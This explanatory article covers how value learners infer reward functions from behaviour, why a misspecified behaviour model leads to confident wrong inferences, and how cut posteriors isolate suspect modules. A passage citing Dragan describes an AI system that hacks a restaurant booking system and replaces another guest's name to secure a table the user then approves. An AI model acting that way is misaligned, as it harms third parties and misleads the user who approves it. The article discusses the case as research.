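# Isolating misspecified components when inferring human values from behaviour

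## How values are inferred from behaviour

A value learner is a system that infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, and then acts on the result. Most value learners represent a person's values as a reward function, which gives higher scores to the outcomes or actions the person values more. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. These methods assume that the observed behaviour is optimal.

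Methods for inferring values from behaviour have different uses. Biologists use them to study animals, and engineers use them when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as a formula. Developers of language models use a close relative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices, then train the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that how much the accuracy of the inferred reward matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants to copy a skill can accept a reward function that the demonstrator would not recognise,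 provided the copy performs well, whereas a system meant to serve someone's preferences has to infer them correctly.

### From choices to beliefs about values

Behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which an agent moves around four locations, and at least three quite different reward functions explain its route equally well. They concluded that a learner should hold a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess, and should revise that distribution by Bayes' theorem:

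P(r | D) = P(D | r) · P(r) / P(D)

Here r is a candidate reward function and D is the observed behaviour. The prior, P(r), is the learner's belief about r before it sees any behaviour. For a planning task, Ramachandran and Amir suggest an informative prior under which most states have low reward and a few, the goals, have high reward. The likelihood, P(D | r), is the probability of the observed behaviour if r were the person's reward function. The posterior, P(r | D), is the learner's belief about r after seeing D. P(D) is the same for every candidate and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

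The learner then uses the posterior to choose its actions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimises its expected loss over the posterior by behaving as if the posterior mean of the reward were the true reward. Later work keeps the same basic method and also uses the posterior in other ways. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the learner chooses the starting point of the next demonstration to reduce its remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

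The likelihood is the term in Bayes' theorem that depends on assumptions about psychology. It gives the probability of a person's actions under a given reward function, so calculating it requires a behaviour model, which is a rule for how values and beliefs produce actions. Under a different behaviour model, the same actions can support different conclusions about what the person wants. Nobody has a record of a person's true reward function to check the learner's estimate against, except in contrived tasks where the experimenter fixes the rewards in advance.

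### Noisy rationality

The simplest behaviour model has people always choose the best option available. It is too brittle to use. A single slip would have probability zero under the person's true reward function, and the learner would discard the right answer for good. Most value learners therefore assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, a person who faces a set of options picks option c with probability

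P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β, the rationality coefficient, says how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best.

With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

P(A | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a person scores tea one point higher than coffee. At β = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance of choosing tea is 1/1.37, or 73%. At β = 3, exp(−3) is about 0.05, and the chance rises to 95%. The calculation uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both drinks would change nothing. This is why Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can reveal relative rewards but not absolute ones.

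A value learner runs the same calculation in reverse, from choices to preferences. Suppose it starts with two equally probable hypotheses, that the person prefers tea by 1 and that the person prefers coffee by 1. After the person chooses tea once, the probability of the tea hypothesis rises from 50% to 73% if the learner assumes β = 1, and to 95% if it assumes β = 3. With β = 1, the learner would need to observe three tea choices in a row to reach 95%. The value of β is therefore both an assumption about the person and a setting for how much each choice counts as evidence.

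The noisy-rationality formula can be derived in at least two ways. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which implies that people pick each option with probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability is an exponential function of reward, the formula follows. Jeon and colleagues instead derive it for a person who settles for a choice that is good enough on average. Among all the patterns of choice that fall short of the best by a given average amount, noisy rationality makes the fewest further assumptions, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. These derivations make the formula a reasonable default, but they are not evidence that people follow it.

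Convenience is probably an equally important reason for the formula's popularity. Jeon and colleagues showed that it fits many kinds of behaviour once the learner considers what else the person could have done. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the learner treats the act as a choice between the robot stopping then and finishing its task. For a sequence of actions, the learner replaces the reward of each option with the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and multiplies the probabilities over the steps. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The reward models in language-model training use its two-option form.

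### Noise, scarce data and misspecification

*Better together* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. This definition distinguishes misspecification from two more ordinary problems.

Noise and scarce data are different from misspecification. The tea drinker at β = 1 chooses coffee 27% of the time. If those lapses are random and occur at that rate, the model is correct, and enough observations will bring the learner arbitrarily close to the truth. When data is scarce, as it is after a single cup, the learner is unsure and reports that it is unsure, and more observations resolve the uncertainty. Under misspecification, more observations make the learner more confident without correcting its error.

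In the Linda problem, people read about a woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites this bias to argue that a fixed β treats errors as uniform random noise when many of them are systematic. Its experiments use training data in which the biased answer beats the correct one three times out of four. Under noisy rationality, the option with the lower reward wins at most half the time whatever β is, so the model can fit this data only by giving the biased answer the higher reward. At β = 1, the best fit puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1. Another thousand comparisons with the same bias would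 not change that estimate, but would narrow its margin of error.

The reversed scores fit the comparisons perfectly, which illustrates a problem specific to value learning. A learner that can freely adjust the reward function can mistake a bias in behaviour for part of the person's values, so a good fit does not show that it has found those values. The error can be detected only when something else constrains the reward function, such as a known correct answer or a second source of evidence. A behaviour model used for value learning should therefore be judged by whether it matches people's behaviour when the reward function is the true one.

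A learner can also remain uncertain when its model is correct, however much behaviour it observes, because two reward functions can call for exactly the same best behaviour. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback leaves some ambiguity if it all comes from one environment, and that feedback from different environments can reduce it. If the model is correct, the posterior reflects this ambiguity by staying spread over the reward functions that fit the behaviour. Misspecification is more dangerous because the posterior can concentrate on a wrong reward function.

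People depart from noisy rationality in many known ways. Skalse and Abate note that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas behavioural research finds that they discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever is available now. Such a person may prefer fruit to cake for next Tuesday but prefer cake when Tuesday comes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. A viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers is exploring, and a recommender that treats each early choice as a considered one will misjudge the viewer's taste. *LESS is More* points out that the formula also handles duplicate options badly. If a menu offers two equally good dishes, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. Listing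 one of them twice raises its chance to 67%, although the diner's real alternatives haven't changed.

Richer behaviour models help reduce misspecification, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for deriving people's biases from the limits on their time and computing power, so that designers need not list them. Skalse and Abate doubt that a behaviour model can be made fully correct, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They expect some misspecification to remain except, possibly, in very narrow domains. If they are right, designers have to plan for a behaviour model that is partly wrong.

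### Models made of modules

Statisticians have faced the same problem in other fields, where large models often consist of smaller ones joined together. Each smaller model, called a module, has its own data and likelihood and shares some parameters with other modules. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a model that relates air pollution to health. One module estimates pollution levels from monitoring stations and climate science. Another takes those levels as an input and relates them to medical records. The pollution level is the shared parameter, and both sets of data provide information about it.

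Some modules usually warrant more confidence than others. For example, pharmacologists generally understand what the body does to a drug better than what the drug does to the body, so when they join models of the two, they have reason to rely more on the first. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) describes the standard set-up as pairing a trusted module, which the analyst takes to be sound, with a suspect module, which the analyst thinks is misspecified. These labels reflect the analyst's own judgement, usually based on knowledge of how the data arose.

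A value learner can be divided into components in a similar way. It needs an account of how the world works, what the person believes, how the person chooses, and what the person values. Suppose a woman walks past a café every morning without going in. She may not care for coffee, which would be a fact about her values. She may think the café opens at ten when it opens at eight, which would be a fact about her beliefs. The door may be locked, and the learner's model of the world may omit this. Or she may walk past out of habit even though she would enjoy a coffee, which would be a fact about how she chooses. An error in any of the first three components can lead the learner to infer the wrong values.

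These parts become modules in the statistical sense only when they have their own data. Some could easily have it. The learner can find out about the café from a map and a timetable, regardless of who walks past, and about how a person chooses from a task with known rewards. In everyday behaviour, however, a single action is evidence about all the parts at once.

### An invented example

In a simple, invented example, a value learner tries to infer how much more a person values a healthy option than cake. This difference, θ, is positive if the person values the healthy option more and negative if they value cake more.

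The learner has one record of 100 food choices that the person made a week ahead, with time to think and no food in sight, and another of 1,000 choices that the same person made in the shop, in front of the shelf. It treats every choice in both records as a measurement of θ, equal to the true value plus a random error that averages out to zero over many choices.

Suppose that this reading is right for the choices made a week ahead, which form the trusted module. In the shop, temptation pushes the measurements towards cake, and because it always pushes in the same direction, it does not average out. The learner's model of shop choices has no term for temptation, so those choices form the suspect module. The shop record might show no sign of a problem on its own, because some value of θ would fit it well, just as the reversed scores fitted the biased comparisons, but no value of θ can fit both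 records at once.

| | Trusted module | Suspect module |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 choices made a week ahead | 1,000 choices made in the shop |
| What the learner assumes | θ plus random error | θ plus random error |
| What is true in the example | θ plus random error | θ, shifted towards cake by temptation, plus random error |

One could argue that the labels are the wrong way round, and that the shop shows what the person really wants while the weekly plan shows what they would like to think they want. The records alone cannot settle this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours the considered choices because decisions made after longer deliberation are better evidence of what someone values. That is partly an ethical position about which of a person's choices should represent them. A designer who trusts the weekly plan has adopted this position, and the example assumes it.

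The example deliberately makes the sound record small and the faulty one ten times larger, as often happens when careful answers are expensive and everyday behaviour is free to collect. Discarding the shop data would keep its error out of the estimate of θ, but those 1,000 choices may be useful for other purposes, such as predicting what the person will buy tomorrow. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses both records together, so error in the faulty one affects beliefs that rest on the sound one. The cut posterior, an alternative developed by statisticians, learns the shared quantity from the trusted module alone. Whether it helps a value learner depends on whether the learner can keep a fault in one part of its model from affecting the rest and still learn from the faulty part.

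## How an error in the behaviour model spreads

A misspecified behaviour model can make a learner confident of the wrong reward function. Under such a model, a false reward function may predict the person's actions better than the true one does, and Bayesian updating gives more weight to reward functions that predict the actions better.

### Where the posterior settles

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model's predictions are from the truth. Let p(x) be the true probability of an observation x, and q(x) the probability under the model. Then

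D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible observation and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the model gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a learner compares two settings of its parameters, under which the observations have probabilities q₁ and q₂. Each observation x multiplies the odds of the first setting against the second by q₁(x)/q₂(x). After n independent observations, the logarithm of the odds has changed by about

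n · [D(p ‖ q₂) − D(p ‖ q₁)]

The odds in favour of the setting with the smaller divergence grow exponentially with the amount of data. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior ends up concentrated on the settings with the smallest divergence from the truth. A misspecified model, unlike a correct one, has no setting with zero divergence, but its posterior still concentrates, because the calculation only compares settings with each other, however badly the best one fits.

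The biased comparisons described earlier show how fast this happens. Suppose a learner assumes β = 1 and gives even odds to two hypotheses, that the correct answer is better by 1 and that the biased answer is better by 1. The biased answer should win 27% of the time under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second. It actually wins 75% of the time, so the divergence between the actual and predicted win rates is about 0.5 for the true hypothesis and 0.001 for the false one. After 20 comparisons, 15 of them won by the biased answer, the odds are 22,000 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis. After 40 comparisons with the same win rate, they are nearly 500 million to 1.

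In the invented food example, the error distorts an estimate that also draws on sound data. Suppose the true θ is 1, a mild preference for the healthy option, and the random error in a single choice has a standard deviation of 5. Temptation lowers the shop measurements by 2, so they average −1. A learner with no strong prior view averages all 1,100 measurements and gets about −0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.15. From the 100 considered choices alone, it would have got about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding the shop data makes the estimate about three times as precise but gives it the wrong sign, so the learner infers a preference for cake that the person doesn't have.

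### Good predictions and wrong values

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes, such as a person's reward function. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt warns that calling such a variable "the utility function" does not make it one. In one of his examples, shoppers like cold drinks on warm days, but the data doesn't include temperature. A model fitted to their purchases may attribute the effect to a recorded feature that happens to vary with the weather. It may also move the estimated values of the drinks closer together, so that noise explains more of the choices. Either way, the model may predict purchases well while misrepresenting what shoppers want.

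Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model mistakes noise in a small sample for a pattern. If someone fits a straight line to a curve, plenty of data will determine the line precisely, but data from a different stretch of the curve would have produced a different line. He suggests judging a model by its predictions across many possible situations, including ones that never occurred. That would show that the straight line is a poor fit, but it helps less with a heavy smoker who would keep smoking in almost any circumstances, because "he values smoking" and "he is addicted and wishes he were not" predict much the same behaviour.

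In a simulated example of procrastination, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which carries a penalty of 1, or waits, which carries none. Finishing in time earns her a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The learner is given the penalty for working and has to infer R. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits for eight days and does it on the ninth.

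Two learners observe Alice. The first assumes she is noisily optimal, with an unknown amount of noise. The second also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After Alice has waited six days, the first learner infers with high confidence that R is too small to justify the work, meaning that she doesn't care about the task. The second never becomes confident of this, because a hyperbolic discounter can care a great deal about a task and still prefer, every morning, to start tomorrow.

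When Alice finally does the work, the first learner's belief about R jumps back to roughly its prior. Under noisy optimality, someone who cared would probably have started earlier, and someone who didn't care would probably not have started at all. The best remaining explanation is that Alice's choices are mostly noise. Random choices are equally likely whatever she values, so they carry no information about R. The learner is now uncertain about R, but if the record had stopped on the sixth day, it would still be confident and wrong.

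### Errors in beliefs about the world

People's actions are also evidence about the world, since people often know things that a learner doesn't. For example, a learner might give even odds that a path is icy, then see three people take it. If the learner assumes that walkers take icy paths 5% of the time and clear ones 95% of the time, each crossing multiplies the odds of ice by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. After three crossings, the odds of ice are 1 to 6,859, or a probability of about 0.015%.

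Now suppose these walkers are late for work, and that people in a hurry take icy paths half the time. The right multiplier is then 0.5/0.95, which after three crossings gives odds of about 0.15 to 1, or a 13% chance of ice. The learner's estimate is too low by a factor of almost 900, so it may send an elderly person down the path. Its mistaken belief is about the weather rather than anyone's values, but it results entirely from the error in its behaviour model.

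Independent evidence about the path doesn't necessarily protect the learner. Suppose a thermometer and a weather report had already raised the probability of ice to 95%. After the same three crossings, the correct probability would be about 73%, but the learner would arrive at 0.3%. Statisticians call it feedback when data from one module changes the belief about a parameter it shares with another. Feedback lets a joint model learn more than its separate modules could when both are sound, but here it lets errors in the model of walkers outweigh good evidence from the thermometer.

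Observing more walkers can make the learner's error worse. If people in a hurry take icy paths 60% of the time, then out of 100 who reach the ice, about 60 cross it and 40 turn back. This learner multiplies the odds that the path is clear by 19 for each crossing and divides them by 19 for each refusal. With 20 more crossings than refusals, the learner becomes practically certain that the icy path is clear. A learner with the right crossing rates would treat the 40 refusals as overwhelming evidence of ice.

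### Two theorems about the size of the error

These examples use large errors in the behaviour model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much harm a small error can do. It proves one pessimistic theorem and one optimistic theorem about a learner that picks the single best-fitting reward function, which is also where a posterior would concentrate given plentiful data. It measures the error in the behaviour model as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

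The pessimistic theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations, any assumed behaviour model and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. The demonstrated actions are also the most likely ones for this person. The squared error in the learner's reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters.

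In the paper's illustration, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter determines whether low or high numbers give more reward. The person's true parameter is close to 0, so low numbers give more, but the person greatly overrates actions in a narrow range around 1. The range can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from noisy rationality, yet if the only observed action falls within it, the learner infers a parameter close to 1. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the data while nearly identical actions remain improbable.

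Their optimistic theorem requires strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, viewed as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

where the average covers the situations the person actually meets. If the divergence halves, so does the bound on the squared error.

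With plentiful data, this bound follows from comparing the true reward function with the best-fitting one. Under the true reward function, the assumed model fits the data worse than the person's real choice probabilities do, by exactly the average divergence. No reward function can make the model fit better than those probabilities, so the best-fitting one improves on the true one by at most the average divergence. Because of the curvature, if the true reward function is at distance d from the best-fitting one, it fits worse by at least c·d²/2, so c·d²/2 cannot exceed the average divergence.

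Log-concavity roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it won't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues consider this natural, but they give a simple navigation task that violates it. In a grid of nine squares, going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

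Even where the condition holds, an error in proportion to the misspecification can be large enough to matter. The food example satisfies the condition, with c equal to 0.04. The average divergence is only about 0.07, so small that a single choice would hardly reveal the difference between the assumed model and the truth. Yet the bound allows an error of up to 1.9 in θ, and the actual error is 1.8, enough to turn a preference for healthy food into a preference for cake.

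Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence for two specific biases, false beliefs about the effects of actions and excessive weight on near-term rewards. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multiplier can be very large. For false beliefs it is 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)², where γ, the discount factor, is the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. With the five actions, top reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98 from one of the paper's experiments, the multiplier is 75,000. Such a bound shows that the error shrinks with the bias, but gives very little indication of how large the error is.

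The experiments are better evidence of how large the reward error is. In three small gridworlds, the learner had to infer the value of a goal, worth 3, from the behaviour of a simulated person who could settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The simulated person either underestimated that risk or cared too little about later rewards, and the learner assumed neither bias. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In both settings, the reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

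In a test with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The learner's behaviour model was a blend of near-optimal play and the imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the imitation's share of the blend grew. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the learner had only one number to infer and each new blend moved straight towards the right answer. A designer who corrects a behaviour model one bias at a time cannot count on the same improvement, because correcting one bias may expose another that it had been offsetting.

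### When a tiny error is enough

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which departures from a behaviour model leave the learner with the right conclusions, given unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no departure. One that assumes noisy rationality still identifies the best behaviour as long as the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best one most often. The biased comparisons don't meet this condition, because the worse answer usually wins.

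Getting the whole ranking of possible behaviours right is harder. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can do this only if the person is noisily rational, though possibly with a different β. A wrong β rescales the inferred rewards without reordering them, but it still affects how quickly a learner with limited data becomes confident. None of the standard behaviour models was robust to any error in the discount factor or in the account of how actions lead to outcomes. The paper left open whether a nearly correct discount factor would at least yield a nearly correct reward function.

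A small error in the behaviour model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all behaviours identically, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the model's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error in the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

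The proof relies on pairs of reward functions that produce the same behaviour at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose a person can go somewhere directly or by a detour with two legs. To any reward function, we can add a bonus of 950 for the first leg of the detour and a penalty of 1,000 for the second. At a discount factor of 0.95, the later penalty counts as 950 when the person chooses a route, so the additions cancel and the person behaves as before. At 0.94, the penalty counts as only 940, which leaves a net incentive of 10 to take the detour. Scaling up the bonus and penalty increases this incentive. A learner that assumes 0.94 while observing a person with 0.95 sees the same behaviour with or without the additions, so it infers the same reward function either way. That function cannot be close to both of the true reward functions when they are very different.

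An error about how the world works can spread in a similar way. Suppose that on a slippery floor, a step to the right goes straight, drifts up or drifts down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each drift. Both average 1 point per step, so the person walks right in either case. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, a step to the right earns 1 point under the first function and loses 1 under the second. If the learner is wrong about which floor the person was on, it may draw the opposite conclusion about what the person wanted.

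Skalse and Abate also found that a behaviour model can withstand every small disturbance of the observed behaviour only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour. Noisy rationality fails this condition, as does every other behaviour model that varies continuously with the reward. At β = 1, someone who prefers tea by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but almost any flaw in the model could hide the difference.

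In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this last proof depends on reward functions very close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have. Setting a minimum size for reward functions doesn't solve the problem, however, because large bonuses and penalties can cancel and leave only a tiny effective preference. The problem also arises in more ordinary cases. A student may revise for 99 days to pass an exam on the hundredth. The hypothesis that the student simply enjoys revising correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days, so a small flaw in the model of long-term planning could make that hypothesis fit better than the correct one.

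### Reconciling the results

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about which reward functions are possible. Strong log-concavity implies that a single reward function fits the data best. It therefore excludes pairs of reward functions that produce identical behaviour, like the pair in the detour example, and the pessimistic results about discounting and the environment depend on such pairs. The experiments by Hong and colleagues also exclude them, because the only unknown is one number, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate note that their negative result about discounting may no longer apply if only a single step in the environment can carry a reward.

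The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between parameters, which makes the two drinkers with preferences of 0.01 nearly identical. Skalse and Abate object that multiplying a reward function by ten makes this distance large without changing any preference, while two tiny reward functions with opposite rankings count as close. The ranking matters more for a system that will act on what it infers. However, Skalse and Abate's own results concern the worst case over a very wide range of reward functions, which may rarely occur. Earlier work on Bayesian inference had a similar split. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 result that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and a 2020 result that inference is stable under a different measure of similarity.

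Prior knowledge about a person's values can make inference much less fragile. If a designer knows that a driver is heading for one of three car parks, a modest error in the behaviour model will probably do modest damage, but the same error may do any amount of damage if the reward function could be almost anything. But restricting the candidate reward functions is risky, as Skalse and Abate point out, because it could exclude the true one.

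*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work on both sides of this debate when it calls reward inference "highly brittle to model misspecification". That phrase fairly summarises the pessimistic theorems but leaves out the optimistic one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about mistakes in people's beliefs. In one of its examples, an evaluator scores code without noticing a security flaw. A learner can sometimes still recover the evaluator's true values, provided it knows how the evaluator's beliefs differ from the facts.

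A learner can stay uncertain about the reward function and still be misled by an error in its behaviour model. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recommends that AI systems stay uncertain about what people want, because this guards against coincidental patterns in the training data. She adds that it doesn't help when people's feedback is systematically biased. In her example, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the AI system hacks the booking system and replaces another guest's name. The user sees a confirmed booking and approves. A learner that assumes the user knew about the hacking will treat every such approval as evidence that the user likes the result, and will become more confident in the wrong reward function.

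Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other sources of data. Whether this helps depends on how the learner combines them, since the learner in the food example still went wrong even with a sound second source.

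## The cut posterior and how it is computed

In a cut posterior, suspect data inform the suspect module but not the parameters it shares with the trusted module. *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models* (Plummer, 2015) gives the standard definition for a system of two modules.

The trusted module has data X, whose probability depends on a parameter θ₁. The suspect module has data Y, whose probability depends on θ₁ and on θ₂, a parameter that only this module uses. In the model of air pollution and health, X would be the monitoring data, θ₁ the pollution level, Y the medical records and θ₂ the strength of pollution's effect on health.

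Ordinary Bayesian inference gives the joint posterior, which is a product of two factors:

p(θ₁, θ₂ | X, Y) = p(θ₁ | X, Y) · p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y)

The second factor leaves out X because, for any given θ₁, the trusted data add nothing about θ₂. The first factor is itself a product, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

p(θ₁ | X, Y) ∝ p(θ₁ | X) · p(Y | θ₁)

Here p(θ₁ | X) is the belief that the trusted data alone would support. The other term, p(Y | θ₁), is the feedback term, and it is the only route by which the suspect data can affect θ₁. It is the probability of the suspect data averaged over every possible θ₂:

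p(Y | θ₁) = ∫ p(Y | θ₁, θ₂) · p(θ₂ | θ₁) dθ₂

This average depends on the suspect module's likelihood, so a fault in that likelihood distorts the feedback term and, through it, the belief about θ₁. The cut posterior simply leaves the feedback term out:

p_cut(θ₁, θ₂ | X, Y) = p(θ₁ | X) · p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y)

Information still flows from θ₁ to θ₂. The learner infers θ₂ for each plausible value of θ₁ and weights the results by how plausible that value is, rather than treating a single best estimate of θ₁ as exact. Uncertainty about θ₁ therefore adds to uncertainty about θ₂.

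Many other distributions would also keep the suspect data away from θ₁. Liu and Goudie (2024), in *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, proved that the cut posterior is the one closest to the joint posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two modules, the reason takes only a few lines. The divergence of any distribution q from the joint posterior is the sum of two parts:

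D(q(θ₁) ‖ p(θ₁ | X, Y)) + average of D(q(θ₂ | θ₁) ‖ p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y))

where the average is over values of θ₁ drawn from q. The first part is fixed once q(θ₁) has to equal p(θ₁ | X). The second part is zero if q keeps the joint posterior's belief about θ₂ given θ₁, and positive otherwise. The cut therefore changes the joint posterior no more than it must. That does not make it accurate, and since it is not the posterior of any single probability model, it also lacks some of the usual guarantees of consistent reasoning.

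### The food example with a cut

To simplify the food example, suppose that the learner starts with a flat prior, which favours no value of θ, and that the random error in each choice has a standard deviation of 1. The 100 choices made a week ahead average 0.20, a mild preference for the healthy option. The 1,000 choices made in the shop average −0.30.

The joint posterior weights every choice equally. Its mean is (100 × 0.20 − 1,000 × 0.30) / 1,100, or −0.25, and its standard deviation is 1/√1,100, or 0.03. The cut posterior uses only the considered choices, so its mean is 0.20 and its standard deviation is 1/√100, or 0.10. The learner is therefore 98% sure that the person prefers the healthy option when it uses the cut, but practically certain that the person prefers cake when it doesn't.

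The feedback term accounts for the whole difference. Taken alone, the considered choices make 0.20 more likely than −0.25 by about 25,000 to 1, but the feedback term shifts the odds toward −0.25 by a factor of more than 10⁵³.

The shop module has no parameter of its own in this version, so cutting means ignoring the shop record. If the designer added a parameter, θ₂, for the average effect of being in the shop, again with a flat prior, the cut posterior would also cover that effect. With the person's preference θ₁ fixed at exactly 0.20, the effect would be −0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Because θ₁ is uncertain by 0.10, the cut posterior for the effect is −0.50 ± 0.10. Plugging in the best estimate of θ₁ would understate the uncertainty in the effect by about a factor of three.

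With a flat prior on θ₂, the joint posterior equals the cut posterior. Any value of θ₁ can fit the shop record equally well if θ₂ makes up the difference, so the feedback term does not depend on θ₁. The two posteriors differ if the designer expects the effect to be small. Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob (2021), in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, discuss nearly the same set-up, with a small sound data set and a large biased one, and note that the priors determine whether ignoring the biased data improves the estimate.

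For example, suppose the prior for θ₂ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The two records differ by 0.50, far more than this prior allows for. The joint posterior splits the difference almost evenly, putting the effect of the shop at −0.24 and lowering the estimate of the person's preference to −0.04 ± 0.07. The cut posterior leaves the preference estimate at 0.20 ± 0.10 and puts the effect at −0.45. A designer who includes a bias but underestimates its size can therefore still benefit from a cut.

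### Virus prevalence and cervical cancer

Plummer applied the cut to real data on human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer, in 13 countries. In each country, a survey tested a sample of women for high-risk types of the virus, and a registry counted cases of cancer. The survey module is the trusted one, and its parameter θ₁ is the prevalence of the virus in each country. The suspect module relates prevalence to cancer:

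log(expected cases per woman per year) = a + b · prevalence

The constants a and b make up θ₂. The module also assumes that the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Pompe and colleagues point out that the straight-line relationship is speculative.

An invented country shows how an error in the line can distort the prevalence estimate. Suppose 20 of 200 women surveyed carry the virus, giving an estimated prevalence of 10% with a standard error of about 2 points. The line predicts 300 cases of cancer at that prevalence, but the registry has 400. Under the Poisson assumption, the registry count is nearly six standard deviations above the prediction. A prevalence of 14% could bring the prediction into line with the registry, and it is only about two standard errors from the survey estimate. The joint posterior therefore shifts towards a higher prevalence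 to fit the line, even though the relationship the line describes may not exist.

Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, compare the two posteriors for a and b and find them very different. They regard the joint estimates as impossible to interpret, because a and b are meant to relate cancer to the prevalence of HPV, and the joint posterior gets the prevalence wrong. The cut estimates relate cancer to prevalence as the surveys measured it. They still describe a straight line that fits badly, but the reader knows what it summarises. Nobody knows the correct a and b, so the example is better evidence that the choice of posterior matters than that the cut gives the right answer.

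### Where the method came from

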